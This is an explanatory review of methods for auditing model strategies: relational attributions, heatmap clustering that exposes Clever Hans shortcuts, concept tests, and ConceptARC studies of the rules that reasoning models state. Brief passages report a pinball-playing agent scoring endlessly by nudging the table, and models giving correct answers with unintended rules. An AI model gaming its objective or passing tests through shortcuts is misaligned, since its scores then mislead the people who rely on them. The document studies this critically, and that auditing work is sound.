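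In the "not bad" example, the query "not AND bad" selects one of the four subsets. If all four subsets count equally, its correlation with the terms is 0.93. The correlation for "not" is only 0.65 because that query also selects the slightly negative term for "not" alone, and the correlation for "bad" is 0.23. The search therefore returns "not AND bad", which most readers would accept as the reason for the positive rating.

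However, the winning formula does not show that "bad" by itself lowers the output by 1.5, which is why "not" has such a large effect here. A reader who saw only the formula might think the model had memorized "not bad" as a fixed expression. She would need a second query, or other sentences containing "not", to find out whether "not" reverses other words too.

### Sentences with "but"

Schnake and colleagues tested their scores by removing words from a sentence one at a time, choosing them according to an explanation, and recording how the output changed. If the explanation is right about which words matter, the output should change quickly. They compared Symbolic XAI with LRP and with PredDiff, which scores a feature by how much the prediction changes without it.

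Symbolic XAI has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses what to delete next after each deletion, while LRP and PredDiff follow a ranking fixed at the start. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive rating. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so PredDiff ranks both low. Once one is gone, the other becomes the most important word in the review, but PredDiff still ranks it low. A fairer test would let the other methods recompute their scores after every deletion. Without that, it is unclear how much of any difference comes from scoring relations and how much from updating.

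Deletion tests also measure faithfulness in a narrow sense, namely whether an explanation predicts how the model responds to missing words, and the Harsanyi terms consist of exactly such responses.

A more informative experiment used sentences of the form "A but B", such as "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". Readers expect the part after "but" to decide the verdict. Schnake and colleagues searched for the best query in 36 of these sentences and report that 93.5% of the best queries excluded words from A and 83.9% included words from B. These percentages match 29 and 26 sentences out of 31 but no whole number out of 36, so the paper may have left five sentences out of the count.

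The best query for one sentence is a local explanation, and the journal abstract accordingly refers only to a "local understanding" of the model's decisions. When similar queries score best across many sentences, the result is closer to a strategy, because it is some evidence of how the model behaves in general. A baseline would strengthen that evidence, since the percentages partly depend on which queries were available. If most of the candidates excluded words from A, a query picked at random would usually exclude them too.

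The researchers also checked the habit without using their explanations. They ran the model on 410 "A but B" sentences, then on the B parts alone. It classified 84.63% of the full sentences correctly and 84.39% of the B parts, a difference of one sentence (347 versus 346). So B contains nearly all the information the model needs to reach that accuracy.

Similar accuracy with and without A does not prove that the model ignores A when it is present. The model made 63 errors on the full sentences and 64 on the B parts. If these were mostly the same sentences, removing A changed few verdicts, but if they were all different, removing A changed the verdict 127 times, in nearly a third of the cases. Counting how often the two verdicts agree would distinguish these possibilities. Another test would be to keep B, swap in a different A, and check whether the output changes.

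Despite these gaps, the experiment is well designed for the purpose of this kind of explanation. The expectation about "but" comes from the language rather than the model, the formulas can confirm or contradict it, and the accuracy figures provide a second line of evidence.

### Faces and a molecule

Schnake and colleagues also applied the method to a model that recognizes facial expressions, using regions of the picture as features. They judged the model's strategy reasonable based on the formulas the method produced.

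They made this judgment after seeing the result, which makes it much weaker evidence. Suppose the best query for a happy face had been the mouth alone. That would sound reasonable, because people smile with their mouths. If it had been the mouth together with the eyes, one could say that a sincere smile involves both. If it had been the eyes without the mouth, one could say that the model had learned to disregard polite smiles. If researchers can find a sensible reason for any result, they can't detect a shortcut by asking whether the result seems reasonable. They could avoid this problem by writing down beforehand which formulas would count as suspicious.

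The chemistry experiment is better in this respect. Malondialdehyde is a small molecule in which a proton (a hydrogen nucleus) can move from one oxygen atom to another, breaking one bond and forming another. Chemists understand this process well, and Schnake and colleagues stated what they expected before they looked at the model. They then checked the relevance of their queries against a physical quantity, so they did not have to judge the result by whether a formula seemed sensible to them.

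The comparison uses a Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for how the energy between two atoms changes with the distance between them. The formula needs a reference distance, which, according to an appendix, came from a simulation that used the model itself. The check is therefore not fully independent, since any error in that distance would carry over to the reference curve. But the curve's general shape comes from physics, and the model's scores were not constrained to follow it.

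The best evidence comes from chemistry, probably because chemical theory is precise enough for researchers to define a proper strategy in advance, which is seldom possible for facial expressions. BIFOLD concludes more broadly that AI systems often learn reliable rules without being trained to follow them. The evidence covers only a few dozen sentences, a face model and one small molecule, which is weak support for saying this happens often.

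### Genes that matter in company

In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used the method to study models that learn from the gene activity of individual cells. (Rezaei Jafari also helped develop Symbolic XAI.) They added a simple classifier to each model to identify cell types, and asked whether the combined model relied on marker genes, the genes biologists use to recognize each type.

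Scores for single genes answered part of this question. Ranking the genes by their LRP scores put known markers nearer the top than ranking them by activity did. For subtypes of blood cells, the markers also ranked higher when the model was right than when it was wrong.

But closely related subtypes share some of their markers. To see how a model uses these shared markers, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two queries. One measured the markers' relevance in the whole cell, including their interactions with all other genes. The other measured only what the markers contributed alone or together. They compared the queries in two models for four pairs of blood cell subtypes, with two shared markers per pair, using only cells that the model had classified correctly.

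The markers alone had near-zero relevance for every pair. When the other genes were included, the relevance values spread much more widely and often shifted towards one of the two subtypes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that shared markers become informative mainly through their context. A biologist would expect this, because a gene that marks both subtypes can hardly distinguish them on its own.

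Almost any two genes, not just markers, might score near zero on the narrow query and spread out on the broad one. One of the models receives a list of 1,000 genes. The narrow query keeps only three terms, one for each marker and one for the pair, while the broad query also includes every combination with the other 998 genes. Running both queries on randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the pattern is specific to markers.

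Some of the shifts have a biological interpretation. In one comparison, two shared markers occurred much more often in the input for one subtype, and their relevance shifted towards that subtype. As with the faces, the researchers described this match after seeing the scores, and they claim such a match for only some of the shifts in one of the models.

### Cost, and the choice of what to leave out

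The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, and the deletion method needs the model's output for each. Schnake and colleagues limit the calculation to subsets of at most four features. This leaves 6,196 subsets for 20 words, which is manageable, and about 102,000 for 40 words instead of more than a trillion.

The limit can hide a strategy completely. Suppose a credit model raises the risk score only if an applicant has five particular problems at once. Any four or fewer of them leave the score unchanged, so every term up to size four is zero. The entire effect is in the five-problem term, and an explanation that stopped at four would be blank. Most relations in short sentences probably involve fewer than five words, but a user can't tell from the truncated explanation alone whether it omits a larger one. She can at least compare the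 sum of the terms with the model's output, since a large difference means that something is missing.

The number of possible queries grows even faster. If a formula may require, forbid or ignore each of 20 words, there are about 3.5 billion possible formulas, even without allowing "or". Schnake and colleagues therefore restrict which queries the search considers. The search returns the best formula among those candidates, so an analyst who chooses them with a particular strategy in mind will find it hard to discover a different one. This matters most for shortcuts, since the loan officers would not have thought to include the file number in a query.

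The deletion method's results also depend on how the researcher removes a feature. She can cut a word out or replace it with a neutral symbol or another word, and the model may react differently to each. To remove a mouth from a picture, she has to decide what to paint in its place. In a sentence of more than four words, the term for a group of four combines sixteen outputs, all from altered inputs. Many altered inputs will be unlike anything in the training data, so part of a term may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs rather than its usual strategy.

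The scores also depend on the model's output for an empty input. Suppose the sentiment model leans towards positive ratings and returns 0.5 instead of 0 when given no words, while its outputs for "not", "bad" and "not bad" stay the same. The joint term then rises from 2.7 to 3.2 and the term for "bad" falls from −1.5 to −2.0, even though the model treats the phrase as it did before.

The propagation version avoids deletion but still requires such choices. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who used LRP throughout their study, found that their conclusions depended strongly on the biological knowledge they compared the scores with, the baseline, and the null model, which defines the scores expected by chance. A careful analyst would repeat the calculation under several reasonable choices and trust only the relations that appear each time.

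### Readable to whom?

Schnake and colleagues call their formulas human-readable, but the 2024 paper reports no experiment with users in its main text or appendices, and the abstract of the journal version doesn't mention one. The claim rests on the formulas being short and using symbols that stand for words or image regions people recognize.

That is plausible for "not AND bad" but less clear for the numbers. A loan officer who reads that "bad" has a relevance of 1.2 in a positive review may well conclude that the model treats "bad" as praise. The score only means that "not bad" would lose its positive meaning without "bad". She might also mistake "not AND bad" for a rule that the model applies to every text. Researchers have tested other simplified symbolic explanations on people and could easily test these too. They could show participants either the heatmap or the formulas for "not bad"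 and ask them to predict how the model will rate "bad" and "not good".

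## Audits that looked for unexpected strategies

Early in the twentieth century, a horse named Hans seemed to understand spoken questions and do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now call a model a Clever Hans model if it gets right answers through a shortcut, meaning a cue that nobody intended it to use. The bank's file-number model was invented, but researchers have found real Clever Hans models by auditing models that had already passed their tests.

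### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that summarizes small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a simple linear model. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object.

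The network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99% for the older model. This metric measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. On horses, however, the two were nearly equal, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model.

Heatmaps computed with LRP showed that the network and the older model recognized horses differently. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. The older model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade. The test score could not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the tags too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that this often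 happens, and that accuracy then overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the tag itself changes the older model's output.

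The older model also recognized boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

### Grouping the heatmaps

Each heatmap explains only one output, and looking through thousands of them is tedious. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. An analyst computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks them all to the same small size. A clustering algorithm then groups similar heatmaps and produces a series of numbers (eigenvalues), in which a large jump suggests that the groups are clearly separate. Finally, a person works out what the heatmaps in each group have in common.

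SpRAy sorted the older model's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The algorithm separated these two groups, presumably because the tag's position in the frame differed, though a person would call them a single strategy.

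The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps. The more impressive discovery made with SpRAy was about the neural network, whose strategy had seemed sensible. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others to make them square by repeating the pixels at their borders. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was usually a plain strip of blue sky, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably.

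Feature scores can support an explanation of a model's strategy, but someone has to build that explanation from them. The heatmaps contained all the evidence, and SpRAy only sorted them. But people had looked at the heatmaps and missed the strategy, and they recognized it only after SpRAy had grouped the heatmaps and someone had realized that the highlighted borders were padding.

Grouping heatmaps probably works best for cues that stay in the same place, such as tags and borders. If a model relied on a small object that could appear anywhere in the picture, its heatmaps would have little in common after they were shrunk.

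People also have to judge whether a strategy is acceptable. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a video pinball game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because the network had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table. The researchers call this a rational choice because the game allowed it, but a real pinball machine would soon have ended the game.

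### When pixels are the wrong units

Some shortcuts are hard to see in an ordinary heatmap, even when the heatmap highlights the right places. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found examples in models trained without labels for the task.

One was PubMedCLIP, a medical image model that converts images into lists of numbers, giving similar images similar lists. Kauffmann and colleagues used these lists to train a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. It reached 88.6% accuracy, counting both classes equally. It classified every X-ray from one source correctly, but for the other source it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of patients who did not have it.

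To find out why, they explained the similarity between two X-rays by scoring pairs of features, one from each image. Each score applies to a combination of features, like the joint terms in Symbolic XAI. The scores showed that PubMedCLIP rated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. Comparing accuracy by source also exposes the problem, but this requires a record of where each X-ray came from.

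CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, also relied on writing in the pictures. A classifier built on it distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture.

Another model inspected manufactured goods by measuring how much each new picture differed from pictures of flawless items. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but also some of the background. Kauffmann and colleagues divided the scores by level of detail as well as by location, and found that the background scores came mostly from very fine detail. They suspected that the model would fail without this detail, so they switched to a better method of resizing pictures, which smooths it away. The pictures improved, but the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. The original heatmaps showed that the background mattered,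 but not that a change in resizing could make the model miss more defects.

### Confusing an oak with a lorry

Another way to audit a model is to see which things it confuses. Boggust and colleagues do this with abstraction alignment, which compares the model's uncertainty with a graph of human knowledge that links specific concepts to more general ones.

For each input, the method takes the probability that the model gives to every possible answer and adds these up through the graph. The value of "tree" is the total probability of all the kinds of tree. In an invented example, a model looks at two photographs of an English oak:

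| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| English oak | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Red oak | 0.4 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0.4 |
| *Tree* | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| *Vehicle* | 0 | 0.4 |

The model gives the same correct answer with the same confidence in both cases. But in the first case it assigns the remaining probability only to other species of tree, while in the second it assigns some to a lorry.

Boggust and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one concept and grows as it spreads out. If v(n) is the value of concept n, the entropy of a level l of the graph is

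$$H(l) = -\sum_{n \in l} v(n)\log v(n)$$

Their first metric, **abstraction match**, is the amount of entropy that disappears on moving from a specific level h to a more general level g, averaged over the inputs in a dataset D:

$$M(g,h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left[H_i(h) - H_i(g)\right]$$

Using base-2 logarithms, the entropy at the specific level is 0.97 for both photographs. At the general level, it falls to 0 for the photograph where the model confuses two oaks, but stays at 0.97 for the one where it confuses an oak with a lorry. The abstraction match is therefore 0.97 for the first photograph and 0 for the second.

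**Concept co-confusion** measures how often a model divides its probability between two particular concepts, a and b:

$$C(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{i} H([v_i(a), v_i(b)])}{\sum_{i} H([0.5, 0.5])}$$

The score for English oak and lorry is 0.97 for the second photograph and 0.44 for the first. Lorry was not one of the model's candidate labels for the first photograph, but uncertainty about the oak is enough to raise the score. Analysts should therefore check the inputs behind a high score before concluding that the model confuses the two.

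The third metric, **subgraph preference**, compares two parts of the graph, such as all specific answers and all general ones. It is the share of inputs for which the highest value in part a exceeds the highest value in part b:

$$P(a,b) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{n \in a} v_i(n) > \max_{n \in b} v_i(n)\right]$$

### What the concept graphs revealed

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to the image classifier that had grouped things by visual traits such as colour. Its graph had 100 specific classes under 20 general concepts. The classifier was right on 67.7% of the test pictures. Nearly half of its decisions were confined to one class or one general concept, and these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Almost a quarter of its decisions involved four or more unrelated concepts, and these accounted for half of its mistakes.

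These figures imply that the classifier was wrong in about one in eight decisions of the first kind and about half of the others. However, the first kind includes pictures where it had high confidence in a single class, and classifiers tend to be right when their confidence is high. Testing whether confusion within one concept is less harmful would require leaving those pictures out.

Some mismatches came from faults in the graph. The dataset's creators had given every general concept exactly five classes, which forced them to divide vehicles arbitrarily into two groups. The graph also separated sharks from whales and dolphins, as biologists do, but these animals look very similar in pictures only 32 pixels wide.

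Three language-model experts then used the method to study how specific a model's answers are. Existing tests compare one specific answer with one general one, but the experts used a graph of over 1,500 words. Boggust and colleagues concluded that language models strongly prefer specific answers. This holds for the BERT and RoBERTa models they tested, but not for GPT-2. The larger BERT model preferred a specific occupation to a general one in 82% of cases, compared with 72% in the older test. GPT-2 did so in only 52% of cases, and it slightly preferred general answers for locations. All these models are small and old by current standards.

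The experts also found unexpected confusions, such as between lawyers and painters. One expert noticed that the model gave some probability to the word "professional" for all 4,994 prompts, and suspected that the training text often used the word in phrases like "is a professional", where it does not name an occupation.

In the medical case study, the four experts examined the labels in 3,372 hospital records but did not examine a model. They worried about how often the records used codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, since a model trained on them might learn to do the same. One expert, a medical coder, explained that her profession tries to be as specific as possible, partly so that insurers will pay. It is useful to find such a habit among the people who labelled the records before training, but this doesn't show what strategy a model uses.

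The interviews with experts lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with any other. The studies show that experts can find things with it, but not that they find more than they would with heatmaps.

A more basic limitation is that the method uses only a model's outputs. If the horse classifier had given every tagged picture a 100% probability of being a horse, there would have been no uncertainty to analyse, and the classifier would have appeared perfectly aligned with human concepts. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little about models that are confidently correct, and a model using a successful shortcut looks the same way on test data. Even a sensible confusion can have a strange cause. A model might confuse two kinds of oak because it has learned what oaks look like, or because photographers tend to photograph both against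 a grey sky.

### Planted shortcuts

These audits all found something, but nobody knows what they missed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) addressed this by planting shortcuts themselves. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a signal to the training pictures of one class. One signal was a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the others were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

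They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to pictures of other classes made it choose the planted class more than 85% of the time. For a sound model, the figure had to be below 10%.

The researchers tested four feature attribution methods on pictures that contained the signal, and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal. On their similarity scale, identical pictures score 1 and unrelated pictures score close to 0. The methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. They mostly failed on the blur even though the researchers knew what to look for.

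The heatmaps also often highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. For dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 on the faulty model and 0.76 on the sound one, so someone who saw only the heatmap could easily have mistaken the sound model for the faulty one. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an auditor who does not know about the signal by comparing the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on pictures without the signal. For the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, so the heatmaps differed. But an auditor usually has no sound version of the model for comparison, and a heatmap of an untagged hand cannot highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also studies unknown signals, argues however that some explanation methods may be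 able to detect them.

This test covers only one kind of ignorance. An auditor who has the training data will come across tagged pictures even if she doesn't suspect the tag, and SpRAy could group their heatmaps for her. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this, so their results are compatible with the discovery of the aeroplane borders. The results do suggest that SpRAy would not have found the blur, because the heatmaps would barely have shown it.

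### Finding only what someone thought to ask

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's score for a class depends on a concept. The user collects pictures that show the concept, and a simple classifier learns to distinguish the model's internal responses to these pictures from its responses to others. This classifier gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then calculates how the class score changes when the internal response moves in that direction.

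For the hand X-rays, the researchers chose concepts based on the parts a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When they also tested the tag as a concept, TCAV showed that the faulty model depended on it. TCAV also detected reliance on the stripes, but not on the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only the medical concepts, however, they could not statistically distinguish the faulty model from a sound one, so an auditor would have seen a reassuring chart with no sign that a concept was missing.

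Symbolic XAI has a similar weakness because it searches only the queries an analyst has allowed. A heatmap is better in this respect because it scores every part of the picture, including parts nobody suspects. Concepts are easier to understand, but someone has to choose them first and may not think to include a shortcut, which by definition the model's developers did not intend.

Ranking the training pictures by their influence on an output has the same problem. The training pictures that most influence the output for a tagged picture will tend to have tags as well, but the auditor has to choose a tagged picture and notice the pattern.

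In an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw explanations of any type gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it 4. The explanations may have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. The warning may also have made some people doubt the sound model. Among those using TCAV and those who saw only predictions, its median rating was 4 without a warning and 3 with one.

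### Searching without a list of suspects

Researchers have tried using software to find candidate concepts, so that an audit doesn't depend on a good guess. One method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this kind of segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

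*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to audit models that rank pictures by how well they match a text. Another model writes a caption for every picture in a dataset, and a language model extracts the things that the captions mention. If captions of the audited model's top-ranked pictures for "person" mention smiles more often than captions in general do, the audited model associates people with smiling.

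A model called AIMv2 favoured smiling faces when it ranked pictures from a dataset of faces for the request "good person". For the request "person", captions mentioned an Asian woman 18.7 percentage points more often among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole dataset. The audit found these associations without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. When Parent and colleagues repeated it on another collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare went in the same direction.

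The captions may be biased too, but Parent and colleagues show mathematically that this need not matter. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile for a share α of smiling faces and, wrongly, for a share β of the others. Then

$$\text{observed difference} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{true difference}$$

If α is 60% and β is 10%, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10 points in the same direction. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest. If the captioning model tended to report nonexistent smiles in brightly lit portraits, and the audited model ranked such portraits higher, the audit could show a preference for smiling that does not exist.

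The method also misses anything that captions leave out. A caption may mention a smile or a necktie but is unlikely to mention the fine detail that misled the model for inspecting goods.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an audit in which software edits the pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by hand. The audited classifier, built on the recent vision model DINOv3, distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. The software ranks the features the classifier uses, then changes one of them in a picture to see whether the answer changes. The audit found that the classifier relied on graffiti, which earlier research had reported, and on the rail tracks, which was a new finding. The researchers verified 40 cases in which such an edit reversed the answer.

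They then used the edited pictures to correct the classifier, which raised its average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% across groups of pictures they formed to test its reliance on tracks. The shortcut had therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on these pictures, so a test score alone would have given little reason to look for it.

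## People and models on the same problems

In all these audits, someone compared a model's strategy with what they expected. Researchers can compare people and models more directly by giving both the same problems and asking each for the rule they used. They have done this with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023.

### A ConceptARC puzzle

A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. In one puzzle, the grids contain several shapes, and the rule is to remove the top and bottom ones.

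ConceptARC takes its puzzle format from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether machines can reason with basic human ideas about objects, numbers and simple geometry. ConceptARC's puzzles are easier than ARC's and are grouped by concept, with ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks.

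People see these grids as pictures, while models usually receive them as text with a digit for each colour, such as 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red. The digits are arbitrary labels, so a rule about colours should not depend on which digit is larger.

### Right answers from other rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 tasks to three models that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to state its rule as well as its answer. The researchers wanted to separate performance, such as a test score, from competence, the general ability the test is designed to measure.

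The researchers sorted the written rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect rules. An intended rule captures the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses that concept. An incorrect rule does not fit the demonstrations.

For the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes, one person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by their number of cells, smallest first, break ties by putting the lower colour code first, and remove the first two shapes. This rule fitted every demonstration, so the researchers classed it as unintended. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest shapes, did not fit the demonstrations.

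An invented example shows how Gemini's rule can work and then fail. Each grid below contains three four-cell shapes, so the colour codes determine the order.

| Shape | Demonstration | New grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | blue (1) | blue (1) |
| Middle | magenta (6) | red (2) |
| Bottom | green (3) | green (3) |
| Intended rule removes | top and bottom | top and bottom |
| Gemini's rule removes | top and bottom | top and middle |

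Repainting the middle shape changes the answer, which no one looking at the picture would expect.

Gemini's answer on the real test grid was wrong, so its score reflected the problem. In another puzzle, where the task was to return the colour in the middle of a row, the score did not show the problem. Claude's rule was to find the colour codes that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. That works for a row such as 2, 4, 7 but not for 4, 2, 7. The rule happened to give the right colour on the actual test row, and so did a very similar rule from Gemini.

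The table gives the results when the models could also run Python code. The second column of figures covers all tasks, including those the person or model got wrong. For people and for models given text input, the figures in that column are calculated from the paper's separate percentages for right and wrong answers.

| Solver and input | Tasks solved | Intended rule stated | Correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
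|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% | 27.2% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46% | 27.6% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57% | 18.6% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39.4% |
| People, images | 73% | at least 54% | 7.3% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that missed the concept or did not fit the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's competence. This holds for o3 and Gemini but hardly for Claude, which stated the intended rule about as often as o3 while solving 20 percentage points fewer tasks. Some of Claude's failures were correct grids in the wrong format, and counting these as correct raises its score to 59.2%.

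With images, accuracy underestimated how well all three models recognized the concepts. They often recognized the concept but produced the wrong grid, for instance by misjudging its size. The researchers found visual errors of this kind in about half of o3's answers and over three quarters of Gemini's. Gemini solved only 5.8% of the tasks but stated the intended rule four times as often.

### How firm the human comparison is

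The human data come from an earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which online participants gave rules only for the puzzles they solved. Nearly 19% of these rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving them out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from about 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people paid to solve puzzles online may just have written careless notes, but the gap between people and o3 could still be much smaller than the headline figures imply.

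People also saw the problems as pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Given the same text as the models, they might have used some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are challenging the claim that models reason like people, which others have based on scores from the text version. This is a fair answer to that claim, but it does not show how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

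Classifying the rules required judgment. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average. The models' answers also varied when the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, as text and without Python. The overall percentages hardly changed, but the rule got the same label all three times in only about 55% of the tasks. A model may therefore have no settled strategy for a particular puzzle, even if its overall pattern is stable. A written rule also may not describe the computation that produced the answer, although the rule and the answer grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers could assess.

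### Higher scores

All three models are now out of date, and scores on ARC's own puzzles had already risen a good deal before the study. The best program in the 2024 competition on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, solved about 54% of the puzzles. A preview of o3 then reached 88% on a different set, and people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. According to Beger and colleagues, leading AI companies now routinely report new models' scores on ARC and its successors.

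A nearly perfect score would rule out shortcuts that often give wrong answers, but it might not rule out those that rely on accidental patterns in the demonstrations, because test grids often share these patterns. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the task is to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A partly covered shape has fewer visible cells, so its density tends to be low. This rule fitted the demonstrations, and according to Beger and colleagues it would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too. More test grids of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but one with a hollow frame on top would.

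The researchers ran this kind of test on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The replacement leaves every puzzle the same for anyone who treats the digits as labels. The model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%.

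This test measures how the model's answers change when the input changes, so it does not depend on the model's own description of its rule. Beger and colleagues call it preliminary and suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. Another explanation is that rows of punctuation are harder for the model to read. Shuffling the digits, so that 7 stands for blue and 1 for orange, would help to distinguish these explanations. The text would look as familiar as before, but any rule that relied on the order of the codes would fail.

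### Ten test grids for every rule

Another way to test whether a solver has the right rule is to make it apply the rule many times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout of shapes, a way of selecting some of them (such as "those inside the rectangle") and an action (such as "paint them green"). The researchers used the program to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and checked them all by hand.

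The researchers tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. So in 70% of the puzzles, it solved some test grids and failed others that follow the same rule.

A solver using an unintended rule would produce these results, because its rule works only on grids that contain the accidental pattern. A careless solver that knows the intended rule would produce them too. If it got one grid in ten wrong on average, it would complete all ten correctly only about 35% of the time. The main results don't include human scores for the new puzzles, so it is hard to say how consistent a person would be.

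The puzzles are probably not the cause. For 68.9% of them, at least one model solved all ten grids. Mondorf and colleagues also judged them no harder than the original puzzles, on which Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7%. They suspect that some models' training data included the originals, because those have been public since 2023.

Results from a small model that the researchers trained only on the new puzzles suggest another cause. The model completed all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three demonstrations per puzzle, but in 58.3% when it had 24. Three demonstrations fit many possible rules, and people use ideas about objects and space to choose among them. A model without those ideas needs more demonstrations to eliminate the alternatives.

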